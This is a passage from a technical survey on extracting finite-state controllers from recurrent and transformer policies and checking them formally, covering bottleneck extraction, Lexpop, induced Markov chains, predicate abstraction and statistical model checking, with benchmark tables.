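Checking some properties of the extracted machine still requires a model of its environment. "No payment without approval" concerns only the events that the machine receives and its own outputs, so the check can cover every order of events without an environment model. Whether a robot hits a moving obstacle also depends on where the obstacle is, so the checker needs a correct environment model. The distilled latent policies of Delgrange and colleagues also had to replace the originals, but their environment model was learned and introduced its own error. For the verified controllers below, someone specified a finite POMDP in advance.

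### Quantised bottlenecks

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, knew of no earlier work that turned recurrent control policies into finite-state machines. They wanted to understand the policies rather than verify them, but their method produces an executable machine.

The method uses a quantised bottleneck network, an autoencoder whose code consists of B units, each rounded to −1, 0 or 1. Koul and colleagues run the trained policy, collect its hidden vectors, and train the autoencoder to reconstruct each vector from its code. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the training procedure passes the gradient through as if the rounding step weren't there. The usual activation function, tanh, is steep around zero, so few units would settle there. They replace it with

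φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x),

which is flat at zero.

They then insert the autoencoder into the policy where the hidden vector passes from one step to the next, so that the memory can hold only vectors reconstructed from a code. A second bottleneck similarly restricts the features the network computes from each image. If the modified network plays worse, they train it further to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they run the network, record which code follows which, and merge equivalent states into a small Moore machine. Unlike in the grid and clustering methods, the partition becomes part of the policy, so further training can recover some of the lost performance.

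A narrower bottleneck doesn't always give a smaller machine. For one Tomita grammar, a bottleneck of eight units gave a machine with 115 states and 96% accuracy, while one of sixteen units gave a machine with four states and 100% accuracy.

On Atari video games, the ranges below cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging |
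|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

In a sixth game, Freeway, the policy always moved up, and one state was enough.

Koul and colleagues traced the losses in Breakout and Space Invaders to rare moments that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the extracted machine doesn't press it and the game times out. Emergency responses are also rare, so a controller extracted this way could easily lose them. A model checker would detect the loss only if the environment model included the emergency.

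The Pong machine also has as few as ten input symbols only because a neural network sorts the images into them. Checking the machine doesn't establish that this network will give a new image the right symbol.

### Why the Atari machines were small

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) examined such machines before merging, using seven deterministic Atari games. Few states had more than one successor in the recorded runs. They removed the branches at these states one at a time, keeping each removal if the score did not drop. In all seven games they could remove every choice, so a fixed sequence of actions that ignored the screen scored just as well. In Pong, the ball's starting position differed slightly between odd and even rounds, and the machine had used this difference to choose between loops, but the choice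 did not affect the result.

They also tried three control tasks with random elements. For balancing a pole, the merged machine had three states and got a full score. For landing a spacecraft, merging reduced one machine from 1,426 states to 41, and its score fell from 180 to 165. The other machine went from 1,389 states to 19, and its score fell from 205 to 147.

Merging equivalent states shouldn't change a machine's behaviour, and in the Atari games it never changed the score. A likely explanation is that the transition table contains only recorded transitions, and the merging algorithm can fill the gaps in any way that allows more merging. A game without randomness never reaches those gaps, but a landing with a new starting position does. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes mostly led to separate sets of states. The three-state Pong machine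 is therefore weak evidence that policies for unpredictable environments have small machines.

### Using failures to improve the controller

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, added the verification step. They first compute a good policy for an agent that can see the POMDP's full state. They run this policy, record the observations and actions, and train a recurrent network to imitate it from the observations alone. They then insert a bottleneck into the hidden state and extract a finite-state controller. The observations are already a finite set, so the method needs no second network to discretize them. The controller and the POMDP together form a Markov chain, which a model checker can analyse exactly.

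If the controller fails the specification, the model checker identifies the critical pairs of memory state and environment state, where the chance of success is too low. The controller may have too little memory, or the network may need more training. To decide which, Carr and colleagues compute the average entropy of the controller's choices at the critical pairs,

H(μ) = −Σₐ μ(a) log μ(a),

where μ(a) is the probability of action a and the base of the logarithm is the number of actions. The entropy is 0 if the controller always picks the same action and 1 if it picks all actions equally often. A high value suggests that the network never learned what to do there, so they generate new training runs that start from the critical states. A low value means that the controller consistently picks an action that fails, and more memory might let it tell two situations apart.

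In the paper's example, an agent starts in one of three positions that look the same and must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one memory state that always goes up succeeds a third of the time. This controller's entropy is 0, so the procedure adds a second memory state. A controller that alternates between up and down then meets the requirement.

On grid-world tasks, the extracted controllers had 2 to 16 memory states. Carr and colleagues report results within 2% of the optimum, but their own table shows that the controllers' expected costs were 9% and 10% above those of SolvePOMDP, a conventional solver, on two of the six problems it could finish. On the larger problems, SolvePOMDP and the other conventional solver ran out of memory, while extraction still worked.

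The largest test in the journal version, *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021), used a grid with 30 cells on each side and a model of about four million states. After 17 hours, the method had a controller that reaches its target without a collision with probability 0.97. The check is exact, but the controller it certifies still has a 3% chance of failure. More memory gave better controllers up to about six to eight memory states and made little difference after that. On a small grid, the whole procedure took 312 seconds, of which training took 66% and model checking less than 1%.

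Carr and colleagues say that the guarantees don't directly carry over to the network, and that the method may fail to find a good controller even if one exists. One reason is the policy that the network imitates. In a task where a rover can test rocks before drilling, an agent that already sees which rocks are good has no reason to test any, so the network can learn little from its runs about gathering information.

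### Lexpop: training and extraction

Hudák and colleagues train the network by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, in a system called Lexpop. It uses PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and a recurrent network with 32 memory units. Lexpop trains the network only on simulated runs, using 256 copies of the POMDP in parallel, and then uses the full model to check the controller. Training takes about 23 minutes on a single laptop processor, and extraction takes another two to eight.

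Even if only the controller will run, an ordinary recurrent network is trained first to find a good policy, which extraction then compresses, because finite memory makes learning harder. Koul and colleagues couldn't train good machines for Atari from scratch, and when Hudák and colleagues gave PPO a discrete memory, it explored badly and learned much more slowly.

Lexpop extracts the controller from about a million recorded steps. It either runs Alergia, with the stricter chi-squared test for merging, or trains a second network, called SIG, to imitate the original network with a memory of at most N states, a limit the analyst chooses. A bottleneck of B three-valued units has up to 3^B memory states, or 6,561 for B = 8. Marzari and Marchesini (2026) criticise earlier extraction methods for this kind of exponential growth in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single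 and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. SIG avoids it by giving each memory state its own unit. Unlike the earlier bottleneck, SIG also allows the memory to change at random.

At each step, SIG computes a score pᵢ for every possible next memory state, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities proportional to e^pᵢ. A random choice from these probabilities has no gradient to train on. However, one gets the same random choice by adding independent noise gᵢ from a Gumbel distribution to each score and taking the largest sum. Replacing "take the largest" with a softmax makes the step smooth:

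y = softmax((p + g)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how close y is to a definite choice. If the three sums are 2, 1 and 0.5, then y is (0.63, 0.23, 0.14) at τ = 1, and its first entry exceeds 0.9999 at τ = 0.1. Training starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually.

Once SIG has learned to predict the recorded actions, the extraction program sets SIG's memory to each of the N states in turn, feeds it every observation, and records the resulting probabilities in a table. For each memory state n and observation z, the table gives δ(a | n, z), the probability of action a, and η(n′ | n, z), the probability of moving to memory state n′.

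### The product and its value

Combining this table with the POMDP gives a Markov chain whose states are pairs of an environment state s and a memory state n. If O(s) is the observation in s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the chain moves from (s, n) to (s′, n′) with probability

η(n′ | n, O(s)) · Σₐ δ(a | n, O(s)) · T(s′ | s, a).

Storm solves the chain's equations for the probability of reaching the target, or for the expected total reward. The benchmarks don't include a separate safety property, but the same calculation gives the probability of reaching a bad state.

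Each Lexpop figure below is an average over the middle half of ten training runs. Values are probabilities of reaching a target for the last three models and expected rewards for the others, and higher is always better. The network's values come from simulation, and the controllers' values come from Storm. The number of memory states is in brackets.

| Model | Environment states | SAYNT | Network | Alergia controller | SIG controller |
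|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 (3) |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 (3) |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
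| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

The performance lost by replacing the network is the difference between its column and each of the two to its right. For SIG, the loss is at most 0.03 in the three probability tasks and between 1% and 5% in the others. Alergia loses up to 10%, and its larger controllers took up to six times as long to verify.

An analyst can also extract a controller from each of the ten runs, compute all ten values and deploy the best. Storm computes these values from the model, so they have no sampling error, whereas picking the best of ten random test results would favour a controller that was lucky in testing.

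SAYNT, the planner in the table, builds a controller from the POMDP without any network. It combines two methods (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023, *Search and Explore*). The first explores a finite number of beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states the agent might be in, and switches to a simple fallback controller beyond them. The second searches through controllers with a few memory states and rules out whole groups at a time. The best controller from the search serves as the fallback for belief exploration, and the best controller from belief exploration guides the search. On one test problem with a 15-minute limit, belief exploration alone reached an expected cost of 18,870 and the search alone reached 8,223, while alternating between them found the optimum, 4,805.

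On the largest models, SAYNT had too many beliefs to explore in 30 minutes and mostly kept its initial memoryless policy. On rocks-16, one of the smallest, SAYNT clearly beat Lexpop. The network scored 11 points below SAYNT there, and SIG lost only another half point, so nearly all of the shortfall came from training. A planner may well be the better choice when it can handle the model, and the analyst then has no network to replace.

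### Families of environments

A verification result for one environment model is unreliable if the model is uncertain. Hudák and colleagues therefore also extract controllers for families of up to 12,000 POMDPs, which share their states, observations and actions but differ in transition probabilities or rewards. After each extraction, the tool PAYNT finds the POMDP in the family where the controller performs worst. They add that POMDP to the training set and train the network again. Choosing new POMDPs at random instead made training unstable and produced much worse controllers. The final controller's worst-case value is guaranteed for every POMDP in the family.

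Lexpop's controllers did much better than those of RFPG, an earlier method, on most of the large families. On a drone task with 3,200 variants, Lexpop's worst-case probability of success was 0.59 and RFPG's was 0.01. This comparison is somewhat unequal because RFPG was too slow on the task to use more than one memory state. RFPG did better on the two families with the smallest state spaces.

The extracted controllers lost more performance here than on single POMDPs. In an obstacle-avoidance task with 7,056 variants, the gap between network and controller grew as the network improved. Part of such a gap can come from the measurements, since the network's value is an average over its training environments and the controller's is the worst case in the whole family. Hudák and colleagues also trained the same kind of imitating network with a continuous memory. It performed about as well as the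 original, so they attribute the loss to the memory limit, which was ten states in this task. A policy for an unknown environment has to remember clues about which environment it is in as well as what has happened so far, which is more than a few memory states can hold.

### What "small" means here

A controller with few memory states can still be too large for a person to read. The controller for the evade-n17 model has only three memory states, but it needs an entry for each of the model's 158,000 observations in each state, or 474,000 entries in all. The memory can be so small partly because each observation already contains much of the information the controller needs.

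A million recorded steps average only about two per table entry, and most of them are taken up by common observations. SIG has to fill in many of the other entries by generalising, and there the table would be an unreliable model of the original network. Storm's result can still be exact when the table replaces the network, because Storm checks the entries as they are, including the badly chosen ones.

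With 314,000 environment states and three memory states, the product can have up to 942,000 pairs. Storm can handle that many, but the size of the environment model limits this approach as much as the size of the controller does.

### Which policies qualify

Replacement works best when the policy has a finite set of inputs and the property to be checked concerns only those inputs and the policy's outputs. The payment policy is an example, and many approval steps, access rules and interlocks have the same form.

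If the property depends on hidden facts about the world, someone has to supply a finite probabilistic model of the world. This is realistic for systems that people designed, such as a network protocol, a job scheduler or a robot on a mapped warehouse floor. Engineers know the possible states, and if they are unsure of a few rates, such as how often messages get lost, they can check a family of models with different rates. But errors in the transition probabilities add up over a run. In medicine, another common use of POMDPs, the probabilities are estimated from patient data, so these errors may be large.

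A policy that works from camera images doesn't qualify as it stands, because a network would still have to turn the images into symbols, and that network would be unchecked. Language-model agents are even further from qualifying. Their observations are free text, their environment includes other people's software, and a table with a few memory states couldn't do the work that people use them for.

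## Checking a policy without extracting a machine

Extraction takes work, and unless the machine replaces the policy, the analyst checks a different system from the one that runs. Several methods check the trained policy itself instead, but most of them need a complete model of the environment, access to the weights, or a policy without memory.

### Building the Markov chain that a policy induces

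An analyst can compute a policy's behaviour exactly if the policy has no memory and there is a finite MDP of its environment. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for this, built around Storm. The tool starts in the initial state, queries the policy for its action, and adds only the states that this action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state, which produces the induced Markov chain. The tool needs just the network's outputs, so the network's size affects only the time each query takes.

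How much this saves depends on the policy. In a taxi task, the policy reaches 252 of the 8,576 states. On a 10 × 10 grid with two moving obstacles, the policy reaches a million of the 1.08 million states, but leaving out the actions it never takes reduces the transitions from 119 million to 29 million. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could check the chain, which took 52 minutes to build and four to check. An agent and two obstacles have n⁶ possible arrangements on an n × n grid, so the number of states grows quickly with grid size. The method still worked on the 11 × 11 grid, which has 1,771,561 states, but failed on the 12 × 12 grid.

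For stochastic policies, this version of the tool followed only the most likely action in each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* shows that this can be very misleading. In a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, it gives a collision probability of 0, while including every action the policy might take gives 1. The property has no time limit, so the probability doesn't indicate how soon the collision happens. Including every action is much slower. On a 5 × 5 avoidance grid, it raised the number of states from 625 to 15,625 and the time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes.

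Language models are slower still, because every state requires a full query. The largest chain in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* had 691 states and took 11 minutes. A small reasoning model needed more than four hours for a frozen-lake task with 17 states. These models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so their poor scores are weak evidence about current models. One model scored well because it had no chance of falling through the ice, but its chain had only four states, too few to reach the goal six moves from the start. A model that always answers "up" would produce exactly this chain, sliding back and forth along the top edge without falling in or reaching the goal.

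An exact result is also only as reliable as the MDP. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a treatment policy on an MDP that other researchers had derived from about 17,000 patient records. The policy achieved the best survival probability possible in that MDP. Gross then removed its input features one at a time and found that it relied mostly on earlier doses, and much less on how the patient's condition was changing. Such a policy may do badly on patients unlike those in the records, and a survival probability computed from the same records can't reveal this.

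The method stops working when the policy has memory, because the chain then needs a separate state for almost every history. Lexpop avoids this by extracting a finite-state controller first.

### Predicate abstraction

When the environment has too many states to list, an analyst can group them. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, group states with yes/no predicates such as "is the speed at least 3?". Each predicate is a linear condition on the state variables, and each combination of answers is an abstract state. An abstract state A has a transition to an abstract state B if

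there is a state s in A such that the policy's action in s can lead to a state in B.

A constraint solver decides this from the network's weights, for all the states in A at once. The resulting graph over-approximates the policy's behaviour, so if no path in it leads from a start state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe from every start state. In a feasibility study that used a racing game on a 35 × 12 map, increasing the number of start states from 100 to 1,000 added little work. The study's implementation requires a feed-forward network with ReLU units, so it can't check recurrent policies.

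Choosing the predicates is difficult. Too few make each group large and the solver's queries hard, while too many make the number of abstract states grow very quickly. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). They start with no predicates and look for an unsafe path in the abstraction. If the policy departs from that path in some state s, another state w in the same group must have allowed the transition, so they add predicates that separate s from w. The method uses spurious violations to refine the abstraction, much as automata learning uses them to refine a hypothesis. Each solver query covers one decision, whereas bounded model checking needs a copy of the network for every step of the run. None of the other approaches in their experiments proved any policy safe.

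In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) extended the method to compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Here a violation is a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit, and it can be spurious even if the policy can follow each path. For example, if the limit is 10%, two unsafe paths with a probability of 6% each break it only if both can begin in the same start state. The algorithm found useful bounds on the paper's benchmarks, while standard probabilistic model checkers, given a direct encoding of the same policies, solved almost none of them.

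The method still fails on most large tasks. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues tried it on neural policies for 26 planning tasks, the largest of which had at least 10⁴⁵ states. With 24 hours per task, it reached a verdict on five policies and proved four safe. They then trained substitute policies, built from AND and OR formulas, to imitate the neural ones. Verification finished for 12 or 16 of these, depending on the training method, though most of the verdicts were "unsafe". The substitutes behind the 16 verdicts reached the goal in 57% of runs on average, against 83% for the neural policies. As with an extracted controller, a "safe" verdict covers only the substitute. In a transport task with at least 10¹⁴ states, the safe substitute imitated an unsafe network.

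### Simulation

Putrich and colleagues found unsafe runs by sampling alone for 18 of the 21 neural policies on which verification timed out. Statistical model checking uses such sampling to bound the violation rate at a chosen confidence level. The analyst runs the policy many times in a simulator, checks each run with the property automaton, and counts the violations. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 runs are enough to put the observed rate within 0.01 of the true rate with 95% confidence. If no run violates the property, 300 runs are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 1%, while a bound of one in a million requires three million runs.

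None of these numbers depends on the size of the environment or on the policy's memory, so the method works for language-model agents too. But at one minute per run, three million runs would take a single machine almost six years.

Simulation also needs a probability for every event, so it can't cover an attacker who chooses the inputs. Start states cause a similar problem. Vinzent and Hoffmann point out that statistical model checking has to go through them one by one. Drawing them at random instead gives only an average over start states. If the policy always fails from one start state in 1,000 and never from the others, 300 random runs will miss the failure about three times in four.

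Still, simulation is cheap to try first, and on the networks of Khmelnitsky and colleagues it found more violations than property-directed verification did.

### Sampling a recurrent policy's memory

Marzari and Marchesini check recurrent policies without building a machine or dividing up the hidden state. They fix one situation, such as standing next to an obstacle, and estimate how many of the memories the policy could have there would make it do the wrong thing:

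1. During training, they record each environment state together with the policy's hidden vector.
2. They train a classifier to recognise which vectors can occur in which states.
3. For the chosen situation, they draw random vectors and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. They run the policy for one step from each of these and report the share that leads to a forbidden action.

On an 8 × 8 navigation grid with eight hidden values, the estimate was 13.4% and took 0.02 seconds. Computing the share exactly with the same classifier gave 13.0% and took 17 minutes. On a 4 × 4 grid, leaving out the classifier raised the estimate from 1.4% to 24%, because most random vectors don't correspond to any real history.

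The result is a share of possible memories, which can be far from the probability of an unsafe action. Suppose the payment policy receives a request with no valid approval, and its four memory states take up equal volumes of the hidden space. One of them leads to a payment, so the method would report 25%. If the three symbols arrive equally often, the policy pays 2.5% of such requests. If requests make up only a tenth of the traffic, it pays 0.09% of them.

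The stated error margins also look too small. On a 16 × 16 grid, the estimate was 0.8% with a margin of 2.6 percentage points, which includes the classifier's 1.6% error rate. But the classifier accepted only 13% of the random vectors. If it wrongly accepted 1.6% of all vectors, these would make up about an eighth of the accepted ones, so the estimate could be off by much more than the margin.

### Does discretising the memory have to explode?

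Marzari and Marchesini criticise the work of Carr and colleagues, arguing that discretising the hidden state scales exponentially with the number of hidden values, which restricts extraction to small networks. They are right about the number of possible codes. Their own largest network has 32 hidden values, which at three levels per value would give about 1.9 quadrillion codes.

But extraction only has to store the combinations that occur. The Atari policies of Koul and colleagues produced at most 2,621 states before merging. L* doesn't use the hidden vector, so the vector's length doesn't affect how much computation it needs. On the ten-state languages in the experiments by Weiss and colleagues, the largest LSTMs even gave smaller machines than the smallest LSTMs did.

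In *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022) check memoryless policies using only the network's inputs and outputs. They divide the environment's states into small boxes, sample five states in each box, and assign the box the action the network chooses in at least four of them. If no action qualifies, they sample again. They then use the known equations of motion to compute which boxes each box can lead to. Checking a policy that drives a car up a hill took almost the same time for a network with 16 units per layer (2,567 seconds) as for one with 200 (2,574 seconds).

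The exponential growth now comes from the environment, where dividing each of seven variables into 100 intervals would make 10¹⁴ boxes. Again, the policy may reach only a few of them. A platoon of four cars, which has seven variables, reached 9,721 boxes. The result applies only to the simplified policy and the box it starts in, which for the car on the hill was 0.0001 wide in both position and speed.

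Extraction does become exponential when the policy's behaviour depends on a lot of memory. If a policy's later actions depend on each of the last 20 yes/no observations, any exact machine needs about a million states, although the policy can store those observations in 20 hidden values. The objection is therefore sound for such policies, but the number of hidden values isn't enough to identify them.

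Sampling hidden vectors also works poorly in high dimensions. If the vectors that can occur covered half the range of each of 32 hidden values, only one random vector in four billion would be among them.

### Which method fits which policy

The last column gives the largest case in the work discussed here and in earlier sections.

| Method | Environment | Policy's memory | Access | Guarantee | Largest case |
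|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced Markov chain | Known, finite | None | Black-box, with action probabilities if random | Exact probability | 1,771,561 states |
| Boxes of states | Known equations | None | Black-box | Proof for the simplified policy | 1.2 million boxes |
| Predicate abstraction | Known | None | Weights | Proof, or bounds on the probability | Proof with at least 10¹⁴ states, for a substitute policy |
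| Simulation | Simulator is enough | Any | Black-box | Confidence bound for the sampled distribution | Task with at least 10⁴⁵ states |
| Sampled hidden vectors | Simulator with visible states | Recurrent | Hidden state and training runs | Estimated share of unsafe memories | 32 hidden values |
| Extracted machine as a model | Not needed for rules about inputs and outputs | Any, if a small machine exists | Black-box | Depends on why the search for counterexamples ended | Automata averaging 319 states |
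| Extracted machine as a replacement | Known, finite | Recurrent | Hidden state or recorded runs | Exact for the controller | About four million states |

Extracting a machine is an unnecessary step when the policy is memoryless and the environment is known. Extraction is better when the analyst can't see the weights, has no model of the environment, and suspects that the policy's behaviour depends on a long history. Simulation is the only direct method that still works in that case, and it covers only the traffic that the analyst thought to simulate. An extracted machine can be checked against every order of events, including one that an attacker chooses, and testers can use it to start from states that random runs rarely reach.

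Extraction is also the better choice when someone needs to understand the fault. An induced chain with a million states is no easier to read than the network, and a violation rate of 2.5% doesn't show why the violations happen. The four-state payment machine, by contrast, shows that the policy treats three refusals as an approval.

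## Extraction from small transformers

The white-box extraction methods depend on the vector that a recurrent network carries from step to step. A transformer has no such vector. For each new symbol, it draws on its whole input again through attention, which gives every position information from all earlier ones. An analyst has to read the state from the activations at the last position, which the transformer uses to compute its next output.

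### Why the last activations may not hold the state

A recurrent network keeps only a vector, so if two histories leave it with the same vector, it must respond to any given continuation in the same way after both. This isn't true of a transformer, which can reread its input. Suppose the payment policy is a transformer that outputs, after each event, whether it would pay a request that came next. The output is no after the empty history, r and rr, so the last activations could be identical in all three cases. The transformer could still behave correctly, because it can recount the requests in its input when another one arrives. If the activations are identical, no partition of them can separate U0, U1 and U2, but L* can still do so by running longer words.

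Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that ordinary training does little to make a transformer summarise its history, because it can look up any earlier symbol.

A transformer can also reach the right state without passing through the states before it. In the payment machine, each symbol is a function on the four states. The function for r moves U0 to U1, U1 to U2, U2 to A, and A back to U0. Combining the functions for two neighbouring symbols gives the function for the pair, so rr moves U0 to U2. Combining pairs gives the functions for groups of four, and so on, so a word of 32 symbols takes five rounds instead of 32 steps. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to prove that a transformer whose depth grows like log T can simulate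 any weighted automaton on words of length T, to any chosen precision. The theorem fixes the length in advance, so a transformer that is right up to length T may fail on longer words.

### A recurrent stand-in or the transformer itself

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) proposed training a recurrent network to imitate a transformer, then extracting a DFA from the imitator with the partition-refinement method of Weiss and colleagues. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that the extracted states belong to the imitator, not the transformer. The imitator also adds a second source of error to a safety check. If a fault is rare in the words used to train the imitator, the imitator may never learn it, and even a DFA that matched the imitator perfectly would then lack the fault. Replaying the DFA's violations on the transformer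 would expose spurious ones but wouldn't reveal faults missing from the DFA.

Adriaensen and Maene partition the transformer's own activations, just before the output layer. They argue that a transformer which recognises a regular language must compute the state that the word leads to, so the recurrent network is redundant. They also extend L* from DFAs to Moore machines, because researchers variously train transformers on regular languages to predict the current state, whether the word is accepted, or the set of symbols that may come next. Each of these is a label on the state, so one method covers all three.

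Their transformers had a single layer, a width of 16 and four attention heads. They trained on 10,000 words of 32 symbols, and the test words had 100. The languages use two symbols. Two of them describe a walk along a row of two or three squares, where a step beyond the edge has no effect. Two others consist of balanced brackets, nested at most one or two deep. Parity consists of the words with an odd number of ones. Each transformer had to name the current state after every symbol, and each extraction had 30 seconds. The figures are averages over three runs:

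| Language | Transformer's accuracy on the last ten symbols | Outputs before its first mistake (of 101) | Runs that returned the target machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ones | 100% | 101 | 3 of 3 |
| Starts with a one | 65% | 59 | 2 of 3 |
| Walk, two squares | 100% | 101 | 3 of 3 |
| Walk, three squares | 95% | 77 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, depth one | 99.6% | 88 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, depth two | 100% | 45 | 3 of 3 |
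| Parity | 46% | 17 | 2 of 3 |

The successful extractions took at most 0.3 seconds. For the language of words that start with a one, one transformer failed to learn the language, and the one extraction that didn't return the target ran out of time. On Parity, the transformers were right only on words shorter than those they had trained on. One Parity extraction had built a large machine when it timed out. The other two returned the correct machine for Parity, but this misdescribes the transformers, because the extracted machines matched them on only about half of the last ten symbols.

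As with recurrent networks, extraction works where the network has generalised and gives a large or wrong machine where it hasn't. But the table also shows that extraction can miss a network's mistakes. On brackets of depth two, all three runs returned the target machine, although the transformers made their first mistake after about 45 outputs on average. The search for counterexamples starts with short words, and it ended long before it reached the ones on which the transformers fail. A safety check on the extracted machine would therefore cover the language the network was supposed to learn rather than the network's actual behaviour.

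The task also favoured the method, because training the transformer to name the state forces its last activations to differ between states. A policy normally gets no state labels in training.

In a second experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained only on accepted words. Four of the languages have a rejecting state that no continuation can leave, like the state B of a property automaton, and accepted words never visit it. The transformers didn't learn this state. For the language of only ones, they got none of the last ten outputs right on a test set that included rejected words. The extracted machines still predicted the transformers' outputs perfectly, so they show what the transformers got wrong. A policy trained only on demonstrations of good behaviour may have the same gap, since its data contain no example of what to do after a mistake.

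### What an untrained network already shows

A state machine extracted from activations can appear correct even if training contributed nothing to it. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, each of which emits one of six symbols with its own probabilities. X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the true states, and estimated the probabilities of moving between them. The error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true transition probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match.

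| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

In the easy case, an untrained transformer gives nearly the same machine as a trained one, because its activations already carry the recent symbols and those reveal the state. Training makes a clear difference only in the middle case. In the hard case the clusters are no better than random, although the transformer predicts the next symbol almost as well as possible. X also replaced the activations at one position with those from another sequence. In the easy case, the output changed much more if the two sets of activations came from different clusters than if they came from the same one, so the clusters affected the network's predictions. In the hard case this difference almost disappeared.

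### The TAYSIR competition

Extraction methods that use only a transformer's inputs and outputs do not need to identify where it keeps its state. TAYSIR, an online competition held in spring 2023, tested such methods alongside others. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as extracting simpler models from trained recurrent networks and transformers, some trained on artificial data and others on data from real problems. The competition judged entries on how closely the extracted model matched the network and on how simple it was. One track used networks that sort words into two classes, and the other used language models.

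Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig won this competition with their black-box tests, which treat both kinds of network the same way. The organisers later released the networks and the data, along with several more transformers, so others can try new methods on the same networks.

### Probabilistic automata from language models

A language model assigns a probability to every next symbol, including the end of the sequence. The probability of a whole word is the product of these probabilities, one for each symbol and one for the end. The corresponding state machine is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA). Each history leads to a single state, as in a DFA, and each state has a distribution over the next symbol. If the language model generates the whole sequence itself, the PDFA is a Markov chain, and a probabilistic model checker can compute the probability that the chain produces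 a forbidden word.

Two histories belong to the same state of the exact PDFA if the model gives the same distributions after every continuation. But a neural network almost never gives exactly the same numbers for two histories, so an exact learner would create a new state for nearly every history. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's method for language models allows a tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, and the probability of an unapproved payment after three histories is 0.02, 0.06 and 0.09. The first history matches the second, and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third, so which histories share a state depends on the order in which the learner compares them.

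Franz Mayr, Sergio Yovine and Matías Carrasco, with colleagues, sort the distributions into fixed classes. With bands from 0 to 0.05 and from 0.05 to 0.10, the first history is in one class and the other two are in the next, regardless of order. Two histories are then equivalent if every continuation leads both to distributions in the same class, so the reasoning of Myhill and Nerode applies again. The drawback is that 0.049 and 0.051 count as different while 0.001 and 0.049 count as equal. A safety check therefore needs narrow bands near zero, because a policy that never makes an unapproved payment should not share a class with one that makes one per thousand requests. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023) entered TAYSIR with the toolbox Neural-Checker, which learns DFAs from classifiers and PDFAs from language models, and finished second.

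### Trees for nested inputs

A tree automaton doesn't need extra states for deeper nesting, because the nesting goes into the shape of its input. In the method of da Silva and Yovine, every opening bracket becomes a node with two branches. The left branch holds what is inside the brackets, and the right branch starts with the matching closing bracket and holds whatever follows. Writing a for an opening bracket, b for a closing one and □ for the empty word, the word aabb becomes

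a( a(□, b(□)), b(□) ).

The automaton reads the tree from the leaves up and gives each node a state that depends only on the states of its branches. Two states are enough for balanced brackets of any depth, one for "balanced" and one for "a closing bracket followed by something balanced".

L* works on trees much as it does on words. The learner runs the network on the word that a tree spells out. Equivalence queries use random trees instead of random words, with the same PAC formula.

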